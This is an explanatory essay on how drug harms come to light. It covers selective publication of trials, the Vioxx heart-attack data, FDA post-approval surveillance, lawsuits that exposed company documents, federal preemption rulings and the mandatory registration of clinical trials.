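For the two newest drugs, the journals matched the FDA's files. Nearly all the remaining mismatches involved the other two drugs, and vilazodone was the worst case. The FDA had seven trials of it, but journals had published only two, both successes. A useless drug has about a 1 in 80 chance of succeeding in at least two of seven trials, roughly 20 times its chance of succeeding in two out of two. A doctor who knew of only the two published trials would therefore have been much too confident in the drug. However, both successful trials used 40 mg a day, and three of the five failures tested no more than 20 mg, so some of the failures may be due more to the dose than to the drug.

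Thirty trials of four drugs is a small sample, and when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared. They think much of the improvement came from new rules, introduced from 2005, on registering trials and posting results, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause it.

### Vioxx

Common painkillers such as naproxen can make the stomach bleed. Merck developed rofecoxib, which it sold as Vioxx from 1999, to relieve pain with less risk of bleeding. In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen for about nine months. Ulcers, bleeding and similar problems affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen, so the trial clearly succeeded on its main endpoint.

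But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The article on VIGOR, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in November 2000, included only 17 of the 20. The article argued that the extra heart attacks were concentrated in a few patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts anyway. None of the three missing patients belonged to that group, so adding them undermined the argument.

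The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005, after learning that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before the article appeared. The authors replied that leaving them out followed the plan, because the heart attacks occurred after the date on which the trial stopped counting heart problems. But the trial went on counting stomach problems for another month, which favours a drug that protects the stomach and may harm the heart.

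Merck had reported all 20 heart attacks to the FDA before the article came out, and the agency put them on its website in February 2001. So the regulator had data on those three patients that most doctors did not. But the article's incomplete figures still showed about four times as many heart attacks on Merck's drug, and the greater failure was in how people explained that difference.

Merck said that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart and that naproxen protected it. This had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. There were so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference, and the true rate on rofecoxib might have been as little as 1.7 times the rate on naproxen. For Merck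 to be right, naproxen had to be strongly protective and chance had to have exaggerated the difference considerably.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether one drug was harmful or the other protective. The choice of comparison was reasonable, because few people with rheumatoid arthritis would go without a painkiller for nine months. In 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials of rofecoxib in *The Lancet* and calculated that by the end of 2000 the trials already indicated about twice the usual number of heart attacks. VIGOR supplied nearly half of the heart attacks in that calculation, so the result was not independent confirmation, but it was still a good reason to run a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. Merck did not complete one while Vioxx was on sale. Documents that Merck later had to hand over in court provide some evidence of what its staff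 believed at the time.

The FDA added the heart attacks to the drug's label in April 2002, after more than a year of talks with Merck. Sales of the drug reached $2.5 billion in 2003. The answer came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood clots affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

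David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the risks found in trials to the number of Americans who had taken the drug. A cruder calculation gives roughly 64,000 extra cases. Americans filled about 107 million prescriptions, or some 9 million years of use if each lasted a month, and in APPROVe there were about seven extra events per 1,000 years of use. Either estimate could be well off, because many people took the drug only now and then, and arthritis patients were often older and sicker than people in trials. But even a quarter of the lower estimate would make Vioxx far deadlier than Elixir Sulfanilamide or Ketek.

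Most of this harm came from the third kind of failure, in which everyone has the data but misreads them. Publishing the three missing heart attacks would have helped a little, but much less than an early placebo-controlled trial.

### How the FDA learns of harms after approval

Trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every harm. Nicholas Downing's team, which linked late approvals to safety problems in a study of 222 new drugs, also found that about a third of the drugs had at least one serious safety action, such as a new warning or a withdrawal, after they went on sale.

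The FDA's oldest tool is a database of adverse event reports. Doctors and patients may report an event if they suspect a drug caused it, and the manufacturer must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared reports with the harms that occurred. In the typical study, 94% of harms had gone unreported.

Reports work best for rare and striking harms, such as the liver failures with Ketek, and badly for common illnesses that a drug makes a little more common. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 older arthritis patients have a heart attack each year, and a painkiller raises this to 15. A doctor with 50 such patients would see a heart attack about every 16 months instead of every two years, a change too small for the doctor to notice or blame on the painkiller.

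The number of reports can also make a drug look more dangerous than it is. After dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors were watching the new drug closely, but few reported bleeding from warfarin, the drug it replaced, because it was a well-known effect. To compare the two drugs, the FDA had to know how many people were taking each.

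That is the purpose of Sentinel, a system that Congress called for in a 2007 law. Health insurers and hospital groups keep their patients' records on their own computers. The FDA sends them all the same program, which might count how many people started each drug and how many of them later went to hospital with bleeding, and they send back the totals. The law set a target of 100 million patients by July 2012, and the FDA met it. In an early version of the system, bleeding was no more common with dabigatran than with warfarin, but that comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. A more careful FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

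Insurance records can quickly show whether a suspected harm is plausible, but they do not replace a trial. They rarely show who smokes or takes aspirin bought without a prescription. Many doctors also chose Vioxx for patients with delicate stomachs, who may have differed in other ways from patients on naproxen. A doubling of heart attacks would probably still stand out, but an increase of a fifth might not.

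The same 2007 law gave the FDA powers it had lacked during its talks with Merck. Previously, once a drug was on sale, the FDA could ask for a new warning or another study, but if the company refused, the FDA usually had little to threaten except withdrawing the drug. Now it can order a label change and set a timetable for it. It can order a safety study if it first finds that reports and Sentinel would not answer the question. It can also restrict how a company distributes a risky drug, and it can fine companies that disobey, up to $10 million in a single proceeding. Congress granted these powers in the bill that renewed the industry's user fees, so patients as well as companies have gained from these renewals.

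Companies have been slow to deliver the studies. In September 2006, before the law, they had not started 71% of the roughly 1,260 studies they still owed the FDA for conventional drugs, though many were not yet due. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed up 614 studies that the FDA had ordered, or companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, just over half of the studies were complete and a fifth had not begun.

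Some delays in confirmatory trials are not the company's fault, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. But the company also has little reason to hurry, since it is already earning money from the drug and the trial can only support the drug's label or undermine it. When the FDA approved aducanumab in 2021, it gave Biogen until 2030 to report whether the drug helped patients. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still has a strong reason to recruit patients quickly.

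## From 2004: injury lawsuits bring company documents to light

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order a new warning or another study, but not to read a company's email. Lawyers for patients who say a drug injured them can read it. From 2004, lawsuits by patients, insurers and a whistleblower brought to light internal papers on Vioxx, the epilepsy drug Neurontin and several other medicines. Researchers could then compare what the companies had published with what their staff knew.

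### What a patient has to prove

Product liability law in American states lets people sue a manufacturer over how it made a product, designed it or warned of its risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026) explains. Drug suits are mostly about the warning, because a useful drug can have dangerous side effects that no redesign would remove.

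Suppose a woman taking the migraine tablet faints on the stairs and breaks her hip, and the label mentions dizziness but not fainting. In a typical failure-to-warn suit, she must prove that the tablet can make people faint and that it caused her fall. She must also prove that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that its warning was inadequate, and that her doctor would have acted differently after a proper one. Published research may help her prove causation, but the best evidence of what the company knew is in its own files, which her lawyers can use the suit to obtain.

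### How discovery works

If the judge lets the suit go ahead, each side can demand evidence from the other, in a stage called discovery. The woman's lawyers might ask for every document that mentions fainting, including emails, marketing plans, drafts of the journal article and unpublished analyses. The company can object that a request is too broad, and it can keep its lawyers' advice private. If it holds back anything else, the judge can order it to comply and punish it for refusing.

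The lawyers then question employees under oath. A statistician who had asked in an email whether "faint" could be changed to "dizziness" would have to explain why, and lying would be a crime.

Judges usually issue a protective order early in a case. The company can then mark papers as confidential, so the woman's lawyers and their experts may read them but not publish them. The public sees these papers only if the lawyers use them at trial, the judge unseals them or the company agrees to release them.

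Both sides hire scientists to say whether the tablet causes fainting. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1993, federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury can hear the expert. If the judge excludes the woman's only expert on the cause of her fall, she will normally lose.

If obtaining and studying the company's files cost $8 million, no lawyer would do it for one patient's broken hip, but 8,000 patients could share the cost at $1,000 each. A panel of federal judges can therefore send similar suits from across the country to one judge for shared discovery. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes this process, called multidistrict litigation, as the main way that big product liability cases against drug and device makers proceed. A few test trials often show both sides roughly what the claims are worth, and the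 company then settles most of them together. As a condition of settling, it may insist that its documents stay secret.

The FDA seldom sees these documents. A company must send the agency its trial data and study reports, but not the emails in which its staff argued about them. The law that lets FDA inspectors visit a company also mostly doesn't let them demand its sales and pricing figures. Reviewers have less than a year to decide whether a drug works and is safe enough. The patients' lawyers have several years to find out who knew about the faints and when, and they are usually paid only if they win or settle.

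### Deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials

Merck had told the FDA about all the heart attacks in its main Vioxx trial, including the three that the journal article left out. It was less open about deaths in two trials that tested whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from the Vioxx lawsuits to compare Merck's internal analysis of these trials with its report to the FDA and its journal articles.

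In April 2001 Merck's staff counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. The death rate was three times as high on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.8, so chance was an unlikely explanation. This intention-to-treat analysis counted all patients in their assigned groups, even if they had stopped taking the tablets. In July Merck sent the FDA a count that covered only deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards. It showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, a gap that chance could produce about 8% of the time.

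Leaving out deaths cannot raise the placebo count from 12 to 17, so the two counts must have differed in some other way, probably in the dates they covered. Still, Merck had an analysis that pointed clearly to a danger and did not give it to the FDA promptly. The two journal articles, published in 2004 and 2005, called the drug "well tolerated" and included no statistical analysis of the deaths, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx Court Documents Show Minimized Mortality Risk*.

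Joseph Ross and colleagues used about 250 documents from the same suits to find out who had written Merck's papers on Vioxx. They found that Merck employees or hired writers often prepared manuscripts and that the company then recruited academics as first authors, a practice known as ghostwriting. Half of the 72 review articles they examined disclosed neither Merck's sponsorship nor any payment to the author. Ghostwriting stops readers from discounting a company's opinion of its own drug, though it doesn't make an article wrong. Ross and his co-authors disclosed that they had been paid consultants for the patients' side.

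### Neurontin's publication strategy

The FDA approved Neurontin (gabapentin) for epilepsy in 1993. Its maker, Parke-Davis, which Pfizer acquired in 2000, also hoped to sell it for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues examined more than 20,000 pages of the companies' documents for *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012). Some came from a whistleblower's case that was settled in 2004, and others from a later suit in which consumers and health insurers accused Pfizer of fraud.

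A marketing assessment from July 1996 advised the company against seeking approval of the drug for preventing migraine, because the application would come too close to the end of its patent. Instead, it recommended running trials only for publication and publishing the results "if positive". Doctors could then read about the drug in journals and prescribe it for migraine, even though the FDA had not approved that use.

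The FDA therefore had no migraine application to review, and its statisticians had no reason to reanalyze the trial data. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to show that journals had exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants, but researchers studying Neurontin's unapproved uses needed the company documents that the lawsuits brought to light.

They compared 12 published trials with the company's protocols and reports. In eight of the trials, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. The protocols named 21 main outcomes, of which the articles left out six and demoted four to secondary outcomes. The articles listed 28 main outcomes, 12 of which were new.

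The company did not publish any of its six trials in pain from injuries or surgery. A trial in nerve pain failed too. The company finished its internal report on that trial in February 2000 but did not send an article to a journal until March 2002, and the journal rejected it. In January 2003 the data appeared in a review that pooled five of the company's trials and found an overall benefit. A medical-writing firm had drafted the review to fit a list of "key messages", but the published article did not mention the firm.

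*Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* (Vedula, Li and Dickersin, 2013) found that in three of ten trials, the internal report and the publication differed even on how many people had entered the trial. One of the three publications was only a preliminary summary. In another of the three, a bipolar disorder trial, the internal report gave 42 patients and the article 25. The company's documents and articles also contained six definitions of "intention to treat". The term normally means that everyone assigned to each group is included, but none of the six definitions did this.

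Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and objected that the researchers' comparison came from a report written for the lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. One of the researchers, Kay Dickersin, had written an expert report for Pfizer's opponents. That is a good reason to check the researchers' work, and anyone can, because many of the documents are now in a public archive.

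### Zyprexa and the archive

Eli Lilly's antipsychotic Zyprexa (olanzapine) can cause weight gain and diabetes. Patients began to sue in early 2003, saying that Lilly had not warned them properly, and by September the FDA had required a more prominent warning about diabetes. In 2005 Lilly settled more than 8,000 suits for $690 million, an average of about $86,000 each. According to Kesselheim and Avorn's *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks*, the settlement kept company documents secret, including data on how often these harms occurred.

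Even so, in December 2006 an expert witness gave some of the documents to a lawyer in another case, who passed them to the *New York Times*. They showed that Lilly had played down its own research on weight gain and high blood sugar, and had told sales staff, "Don't introduce the issue!!!" The judge ruled that the leak had broken the protective order and told the people involved to return the documents. In 2012 some olanzapine documents were still under seal, according to *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*.

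Papers that do become public often go to the Drug Industry Documents Archive at the University of California, San Francisco, where anyone can read them online. The archive holds Neurontin papers from both cases and about 1,500 documents on Wyeth's menopause drug Prempro. More than 14,000 patients had sued Wyeth over breast cancer, according to *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, and the Prempro documents showed how the company had used ghostwriters to promote the drug. These documents became public only because the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* asked the court to unseal them.

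Doctors can use such documents to reassess a drug. Therapeutics Initiative's *Gabapentin for pain* (2009), a bulletin for doctors in British Columbia, drew on a review that included trial reports the Neurontin litigation had made public. Gabapentin then cost the province more than $30 million a year, 63% of it public money.

### Researchers of last resort

Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn, two doctors at Harvard, argued in January 2007 that the courts help define the risks of drugs, because discovery brings out information that companies have kept to themselves and the prospect of heavy damages encourages companies to disclose it earlier. They examined eight drugs that had recently been the subject of lawsuits or government investigations.

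Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. Court documents showed that by 1999 the company had received reports suggesting that muscle breakdown was ten times as common with cerivastatin as with similar drugs. Bayer hadn't processed all of these reports. A Bayer official wrote that the company must give the FDA bad news if asked, but "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them".

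The maker of troglitazone, a diabetes drug, described some patients' liver enzymes as more than three times the normal level. This was true but understated the problem, because some patients' levels were over 20 times normal. An expert also testified that 20 patients on troglitazone had dropped out of placebo-controlled trials because of abnormal liver tests, compared with almost none on placebo.

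Lawsuits can also expose a regulator's mistakes, which the regulator's own inspectors are unlikely to do. Documents about cisapride, a stomach drug that could disturb the heartbeat, showed that the FDA had negotiated with the manufacturer for five years over changes to the drug's label. Doctors could not see all the data the agency had on the drug's harms. Kesselheim and Avorn concluded that lawyers and their clients often end up as "drug safety researchers of last resort".

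The examples show convincingly what discovery can find, but not how often it finds anything. Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that were already notorious, and they acknowledge that new trials and experience with the drugs also contributed to the changes they describe. For instance, researchers had published on Zyprexa's link with diabetes before the suits began. The FDA also gained the power to order label changes later in 2007, which should make lawsuits less necessary for getting a warning onto a label.

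### Late, secret and sometimes wrong

Lawsuits usually bring out evidence too late for the patients who needed it. The Vioxx article had been out for five years, and the drug was already off the market, when lawyers' demands revealed the three heart attacks missing from it. Psaty and Kronmal published Merck's count of deaths seven years after Merck's staff had made it. Such delays are hard to avoid because people sue over a drug only after they think it has harmed them.

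Secrecy is easier to fix. Patients who settle get paid, the company protects its reputation, and neither has much reason to think about people still taking the drug. But a judge can refuse to seal documents that bear on public health, and a government that sues can insist that the company's documents be published. Several American states did this when they settled with opioid companies, and millions of those companies' documents are now online.

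Paid experts can also mislead a court. *Deconstructing Plaintiffs' Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (Horowitz and Slonim, 2016) describes several cases from the point of view of lawyers who defend companies. In 2006 a journal published a study linking Viagra to a form of blindness, and the study's lead author became the main expert for patients suing Pfizer. The judge at first accepted the study, largely because it had passed peer review, but allowed Pfizer to demand the data. The data showed that some of the people counted as Viagra users had developed the eye condition before they first took the drug, and the judge then found the study unreliable.

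In another case, lawyers suing over the acne drug Accutane helped pay for a brain-scan study that linked it to depression. The researcher later admitted he had not followed the methods in his article, and he could not produce much of the data. A court barred the patients' expert from relying on the study.

Horowitz and Slonim rightly present these cases as warnings about the patients' side. But in both cases the courts caught the problem by examining the researcher's data and methods, which the journals' reviewers had not done. Patients' lawyers examine a company's data and methods in much the same way.

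### Bendectin

Lawsuits can drive a safe drug off the market even when the company wins most of them. Merrell, the company that had falsified data on MER/29, also sold Bendectin, a treatment for morning sickness. In the late 1970s people began to claim that Bendectin caused birth defects. *Public Health Impact of Litigation*, an unsigned memo that argues against such suits, says that Merrell won two-thirds of the trials but stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the legal costs. It also says that hospital admissions for morning sickness doubled without the drug.

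Kesselheim and Avorn, who favour a role for the courts, agree that the Bendectin suits had a flawed scientific basis and that the drug was probably safe. If it had been causing many birth defects, they should have become less common after it left the market, but they did not. In 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name. For the 30 years before that, American women had no approved drug for morning sickness, although they could buy both ingredients separately.

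Most of the juries reached the right answer, so better verdicts alone might not have kept Bendectin on the market. Stopping weak cases before trial would have helped. The 1993 Supreme Court ruling that requires federal judges to screen expert testimony came from a Bendectin case, but Merrell had withdrawn the drug ten years earlier.

### Do lawsuits stop companies from developing new products?

Critics of product liability fear that many other drugs never reach patients because companies expect to be sued. In *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Garber (2013) concluded that nobody can tell whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs. Almost all the plausible cases of liability making drugs scarcer or more expensive dated from before 1990. Garber thought liability discouraged companies from withholding safety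 information from the FDA and doctors, but also encouraged them to add useless warnings.

There is better evidence on medical devices. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A large set of suits over one type of device took about seven years on average. During that time, the company being sued was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell new devices of that type. Competitors making the same type of device also applied less often, though by less. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and applications recovered soon after the suits ended.

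Devices that companies introduced during or after the suits were also less likely to appear in reports of deaths and injuries. So some of the lost applications may have been for devices that patients were better off without, though the study can't show how many. Drugs may be different, because a company can alter a device more easily than a drug's molecule.

Galasso and Luo also found that public information about harms had a large effect on whether people sued. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept some reports of harm from about 100 types of device in a database that the public could not see. The courts therefore depend partly on the regulator as a safeguard, since patients may not suspect a product if the regulator doesn't publish the reports.

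### When federal approval blocks a suit

A jury that finds a label inadequate is in effect disagreeing with the federal agency that approved it. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption, so companies often argue that the agency's approval protects them. If a judge agrees at the start, the suit ends before discovery, so the patient gets no money and the company doesn't have to hand over its files.

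Some federal laws contain an express preemption clause, which forbids states from adding their own requirements. The law on prescription drugs has no such clause, so judges ask whether the company could have obeyed both federal and state law. The results vary a good deal between products.

| Product | Express clause? | Can an injured person sue over the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Brand-name prescription drug | No | Usually, unless the FDA had the evidence and refused the warning |
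| Generic prescription drug | No | Generally not |
| Device with full FDA approval | Yes | Generally not, unless the company also broke a federal rule |
| Device cleared as similar to an older one | Yes | Usually |
| Over-the-counter drug | Yes, but it exempts product liability | Usually |
| Pesticide | Yes | Not if the government approved the label without that warning |

The Supreme Court decided the main device case, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in 2008. Charles Riegel had sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most rigorous process, and the Court held that a state could not impose different safety requirements after such an approval. Earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had allowed suits over devices that the FDA had cleared only because they were "substantially equivalent" to existing ones (Congressional Research Service, 2013).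 Galasso and Luo found that suits over fully approved devices fell after *Riegel*.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), however, the Court allowed injury suits over the warnings on brand-name drugs. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost an arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth could have obeyed both the FDA and state law. The Court said it would block such a suit only if there was "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

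The maker of a generic drug must use the same label as the brand-name version and can't change it alone. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court therefore held that patients could not sue generic companies for failing to strengthen a warning. *Brand Name Preemption* (Lindenfeld, 2017) reports that generics made up nearly 86% of prescriptions by 2017, so the ruling affects most patients. It probably harms patients more than it limits the evidence that lawsuits uncover, because generic companies rely on the original maker's trials and have fewer secrets about them.

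*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) clarified what a brand-name company has to prove. Patients had sued Merck because its bone drug Fosamax carried no warning about broken thighbones. The Court said a company must show that it "fully informed" the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the change. A lower court later decided that the FDA's letter to Merck was too ambiguous to prove this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to rehear the case in June 2025, so 1,046 suits could continue, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

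The *Albrecht* test gives companies a good reason to be open with the FDA, since a company that withholds its evidence cannot use the FDA's refusal as a defense. Makers of fully approved devices lack this incentive because their protection comes from the approval itself. In *Buckman* (2001), the Court held that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, leaving such cases to the federal government. Some courts, however, let patients sue device makers for failing to report harms to the agency.

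### Monsanto v. Durnell

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court extended the reasoning in *Riegel* to pesticides. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned about cancer (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's main ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, but a World Health Organization agency had called it a probable cause in 2015.

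The pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court treated a duty to warn under state law as such a requirement, as it had in an earlier case. It held, by seven votes to two, that Missouri's duty differed from federal law, because Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved and that label had no cancer warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that federal law also bans inadequate warnings, so Missouri's duty added nothing new. The majority thought this comparison was far too general.

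Durnell also argued that new evidence can appear long before an agency changes a label. The Court answered that companies must report new evidence of harm to the EPA, that the agency can demand more studies, and that outsiders can petition it. The first of these safeguards depends on companies reporting what they know, and the case of the drug benoxaprofen, whose maker did not report deaths abroad, suggests that they may not. Plaintiffs' lawyers might have found such a failure through discovery, but many suits over pesticide labels will now end before that stage.

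*Riegel* had already blocked most suits over warnings for fully approved medical devices. Defence lawyers hope to use *Durnell* against the remaining suits. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) argues that *Durnell* undermines suits based on general federal duties, including those over unreported harms. The Supreme Court did not decide that question.

The effect on over-the-counter drugs is limited. The law firm Dechert (2026) points out that the Court listed their preemption clause among several with similar wording. But the same statute, the U.S. Code's *National uniformity for nonprescription drugs*, does not affect liability under a state's product liability law. A patient injured by an over-the-counter painkiller can therefore still sue over its warning, but a buyer who only wants a refund because the painkiller didn't work may not be able to. McGuireWoods' *Product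 Liability and Mass Tort Monitor* (2026) notes the same exemption for cosmetics, but none for food labels.

A ruling five weeks after *Durnell* shows how FDA labeling rules can block refund suits. Customers had sued the makers of cold remedies containing phenylephrine, saying that they had bought $12 billion worth of a decongestant that didn't work when swallowed. In 2023 the FDA's own advisers had agreed with them by 16 votes to none. But FDA rules still required companies to label the ingredient as a decongestant, so a federal appeals court blocked most of the claims, according to *FDCA mostly preempts claims against ineffective decongestant* (2026). The court allowed claims over the words "Maximum Strength", which the companies had chosen to add. It sent back to the lower court the question of whether companies whose products had individual FDA approval should have updated their labels.

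*Durnell* does not change the rule for prescription drugs. The Court based its decision on the wording of an express clause that the prescription drug law doesn't have, and did not consider whether Monsanto could have obeyed both federal and state law. The majority also thought Monsanto needed the EPA's permission to add a cancer warning. A brand-name drug company can add one first and seek the FDA's approval afterwards.

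## From 2005: trials are registered in advance and results must be posted

Lawsuits revealed hidden trials, but years late and only for drugs that many people had sued over. With a trial register, the sponsor lists each trial publicly before anyone knows the result, so if a trial fails and the sponsor doesn't report it, people can see that the results are missing.

### One success in five tries

Selective reporting means publishing or emphasizing some trials, outcomes or analyses and leaving out others because of their results. Suppose the migraine tablet does nothing. Each trial then has a 2.5% chance (α) of a false positive. The chance that *k* separate trials all avoid a false positive is (1 − α)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

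| Trials of a useless tablet | Chance of at least one success to publish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 22.4% |
| 40 | 63.7% |

After five tries, the company has about a 12% chance of at least one success, nearly five times what a reader of that one article would assume.

Knowing about the other four trials can reverse the conclusion drawn from the article. If a working tablet would succeed in 80% of trials, a success in a single trial is 32 times as likely with a working tablet as with a useless one. But exactly one success in five trials is about 18 times as likely with a useless tablet (about 11%) as with a working one (0.6%).

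Hidden failures would also undermine the two-trial rule. If each trial cost $100 million and no failures could be hidden, testing a useless drug would be profitable only if approval was worth more than $164 billion. A company that could hide its failures would just run trials until two succeeded. That would take 80 trials on average and cost $8 billion, so an approval worth $10 billion would make it profitable. No company could recruit patients for 80 large trials unnoticed, and the FDA knows about most trials that support an application. But small trials meant only for journals are much cheaper and easier to leave unreported.

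Measuring many outcomes within one trial, as Study 329 did, also gives a company extra chances of a favorable result. The article on that trial replaced the planned main outcome with one that came out better, which is called outcome switching. A register entry is dated and names the main outcome, and later changes stay visible. If the entry gives the main outcome as migraine days in the third month and the article features the worst headache of the first week, any reader can see the switch. This works only if the entry is precise, because "headache severity" alone leaves the company free to choose the scale and the week.

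### How registration became a duty

In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, mainly to help patients find trials they could join. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and has become the largest register in the world, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022). Many sponsors ignored the early rules, and *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) noted that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration.

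Medical journals had a more effective way to press companies to register trials. In September 2004, weeks after GSK settled with New York over paroxetine, a committee of editors from leading journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and sponsors of older trials had until September 2005 to register them. A company that wants to be able to publish a trial must therefore register it before knowing whether it will succeed, so the register also includes trials that go on to fail.

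The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. But many other journals kept publishing unregistered trials. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies and estimated that the share of published randomised trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. The journals' rule also doesn't affect a company that never intends to publish.

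The 2007 law that let the FDA order new warnings closed part of this gap. It required sponsors to register most drug and device trials after phase 1 and to post results. A federal rule issued in 2016, which took effect in January 2017, extended the requirement to post results to products that the FDA had not approved. Before that, a company could abandon a drug and keep its failed trials private, even if other companies were giving patients similar drugs.

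People still disagreed about whether results had to be posted for older trials of products that the FDA approved after the trial had ended. Charles Seife, the journalism professor who had searched the FDA's inspection files, and a former FDA official sued over the question. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that results had to be posted for such trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

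### What a sponsor has to enter

| Deadline | What the sponsor enters |
|---|---|
| 21 days after the first patient enrols | The trial's purpose and design, who can join, and the main and secondary outcomes |
| One year after the last patient's final measurement for the main outcome | How many patients started and finished, results for each main and secondary outcome, deaths and other adverse events, the protocol and the analysis plan |

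A company that is seeking approval, or plans to, can delay posting the results for up to two more years. The sponsor can also ask for an extension for good cause or, in rare cases, a waiver.

The law exempts phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of devices. An American trial like the one for TGN1412, the antibody that nearly killed six volunteers, could therefore stay off the register, although its results would be very useful to anyone planning to test a similar drug. The law also generally exempts trials with no link to the United States. If the migraine company ran its small trial abroad, with tablets made abroad and no FDA permission, it might not have to register the trial or report the faints.

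### Avandia

GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, is an example of how outsiders can use a register. The FDA had approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. No trial had been large or long enough to show how the drug affected the risk of heart attacks, which kill many people with diabetes.

Under its 2004 settlement over paroxetine, GSK put summaries of its trials online, including many unpublished trials of Avandia. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician there, combined these with trials from journals and FDA files. Their pooled analysis of 42 trials appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2007. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia than on placebo or other diabetes drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%. The odds of dying from heart disease or stroke were 64% higher, but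 chance could explain that difference.

Nissen and Wolski were right to compare patients within each trial first and then combine the comparisons. In the totals behind these figures, about 15,600 patients on Avandia had 86 heart attacks and about 12,300 others had 72, so the rate is slightly lower on Avandia. But many trials had two or three times as many patients on Avandia as in the comparison group, and these trials often had few heart attacks in either group, so adding everyone together dilutes Avandia's rate.

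Their critics had better objections. Most of the trials were short, and none of the small ones had set out to count heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski had only summaries, so they could not check individual cases or their timing. They also left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease. Other statisticians who included those trials, or combined the results differently, found a smaller increase in risk that could have been due to chance.

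The FDA already knew of the possible danger, because in August 2006 GSK had given it a pooled analysis that showed about 30% more heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The agency was still studying that analysis when Nissen and Wolski published. It strengthened the drug's warnings later in 2007.

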